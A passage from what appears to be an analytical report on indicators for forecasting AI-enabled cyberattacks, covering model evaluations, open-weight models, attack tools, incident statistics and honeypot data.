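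| Public closed models | Open-weight models, by about 4 to 7 months | AI companies | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Safeguards block much of what the model can do |
| Open-weight models | Cheap attacks that no developer can cut off, by weeks to months | AISI, CAISI, Lyptus | Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 5 months behind | Developers choose flattering tests |
| Ready-made tools | A rise in attacks, by weeks to a year | CISA, FBI, security firms | 8,427 Artex panels seen from June to late November 2026 | Researchers and authorised testers run some of them |
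| Observed attacks | Reported losses, by months | NCSC, FBI, CISA, security firms | Signs of AI in 8% of incidents Rapid7 tracked, third quarter of 2026 | Investigators miss AI use, or get better at spotting it |
| Losses | Nothing | FBI, insurers | Nearly $21 billion in 2025 (FBI) | Includes fraud and doesn't isolate AI |

The private tests should give the earliest warning, but the public often sees the results late. AISI published its GPT-6.2 Astra result two weeks after the model's release. Open-weight models may get even less scrutiny before release, since the US government's voluntary testing framework reportedly doesn't cover them (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

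Attackers can also skip steps. Risky Business' *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot* describes one hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. The case became public in June 2026, about seven months after Opus 4.5 came out. Someone watching only open-weight models would have missed it.

For most organisations, the combination of open-weight models and free tools is probably the most useful indicator to watch. It came before the rise of autumn 2026, whereas tools alone gave a false alarm in 2025. Loss figures for 2026 won't appear until 2027, but the number of victims that ransomware gangs name on their websites is available sooner. That number rose by 46% in 2025, to 8,835, according to BriefGlance's *Rapid7 Report*. However, gangs can invent victims, and those who pay quickly may never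 be listed.

### Figures that nobody publishes yet

No tester regularly publishes how often agents succeed against a live security team. AISI's planned defended ranges would be most informative if it ran the same model with and without defenders, to show forecasters how much defenders reduce the model's success. Including a free framework with a current open-weight model would also help, because many criminals use that combination.

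There is also no reliable measure of how many attacks involve AI. If investigators recognise AI in only a third of the attacks that use it, Townsend's figure of 8% would mean a true share of 24%. If they came to recognise two-thirds, the reported share would double to 16% even if attackers did nothing differently. Investigators could estimate their error by examining staged attacks, some by people and some by agents, and checking how often they guess right.

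Decoy systems could supply the missing count of failed attacks. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers exploit 61 flaws, only 12 of which were in CISA's catalogue. If VulnCheck and others published monthly counts of attempted and successful attacks per machine, a rise in automated attacks would show up within weeks. Researchers would still learn little from decoys about spies who choose their targets carefully.
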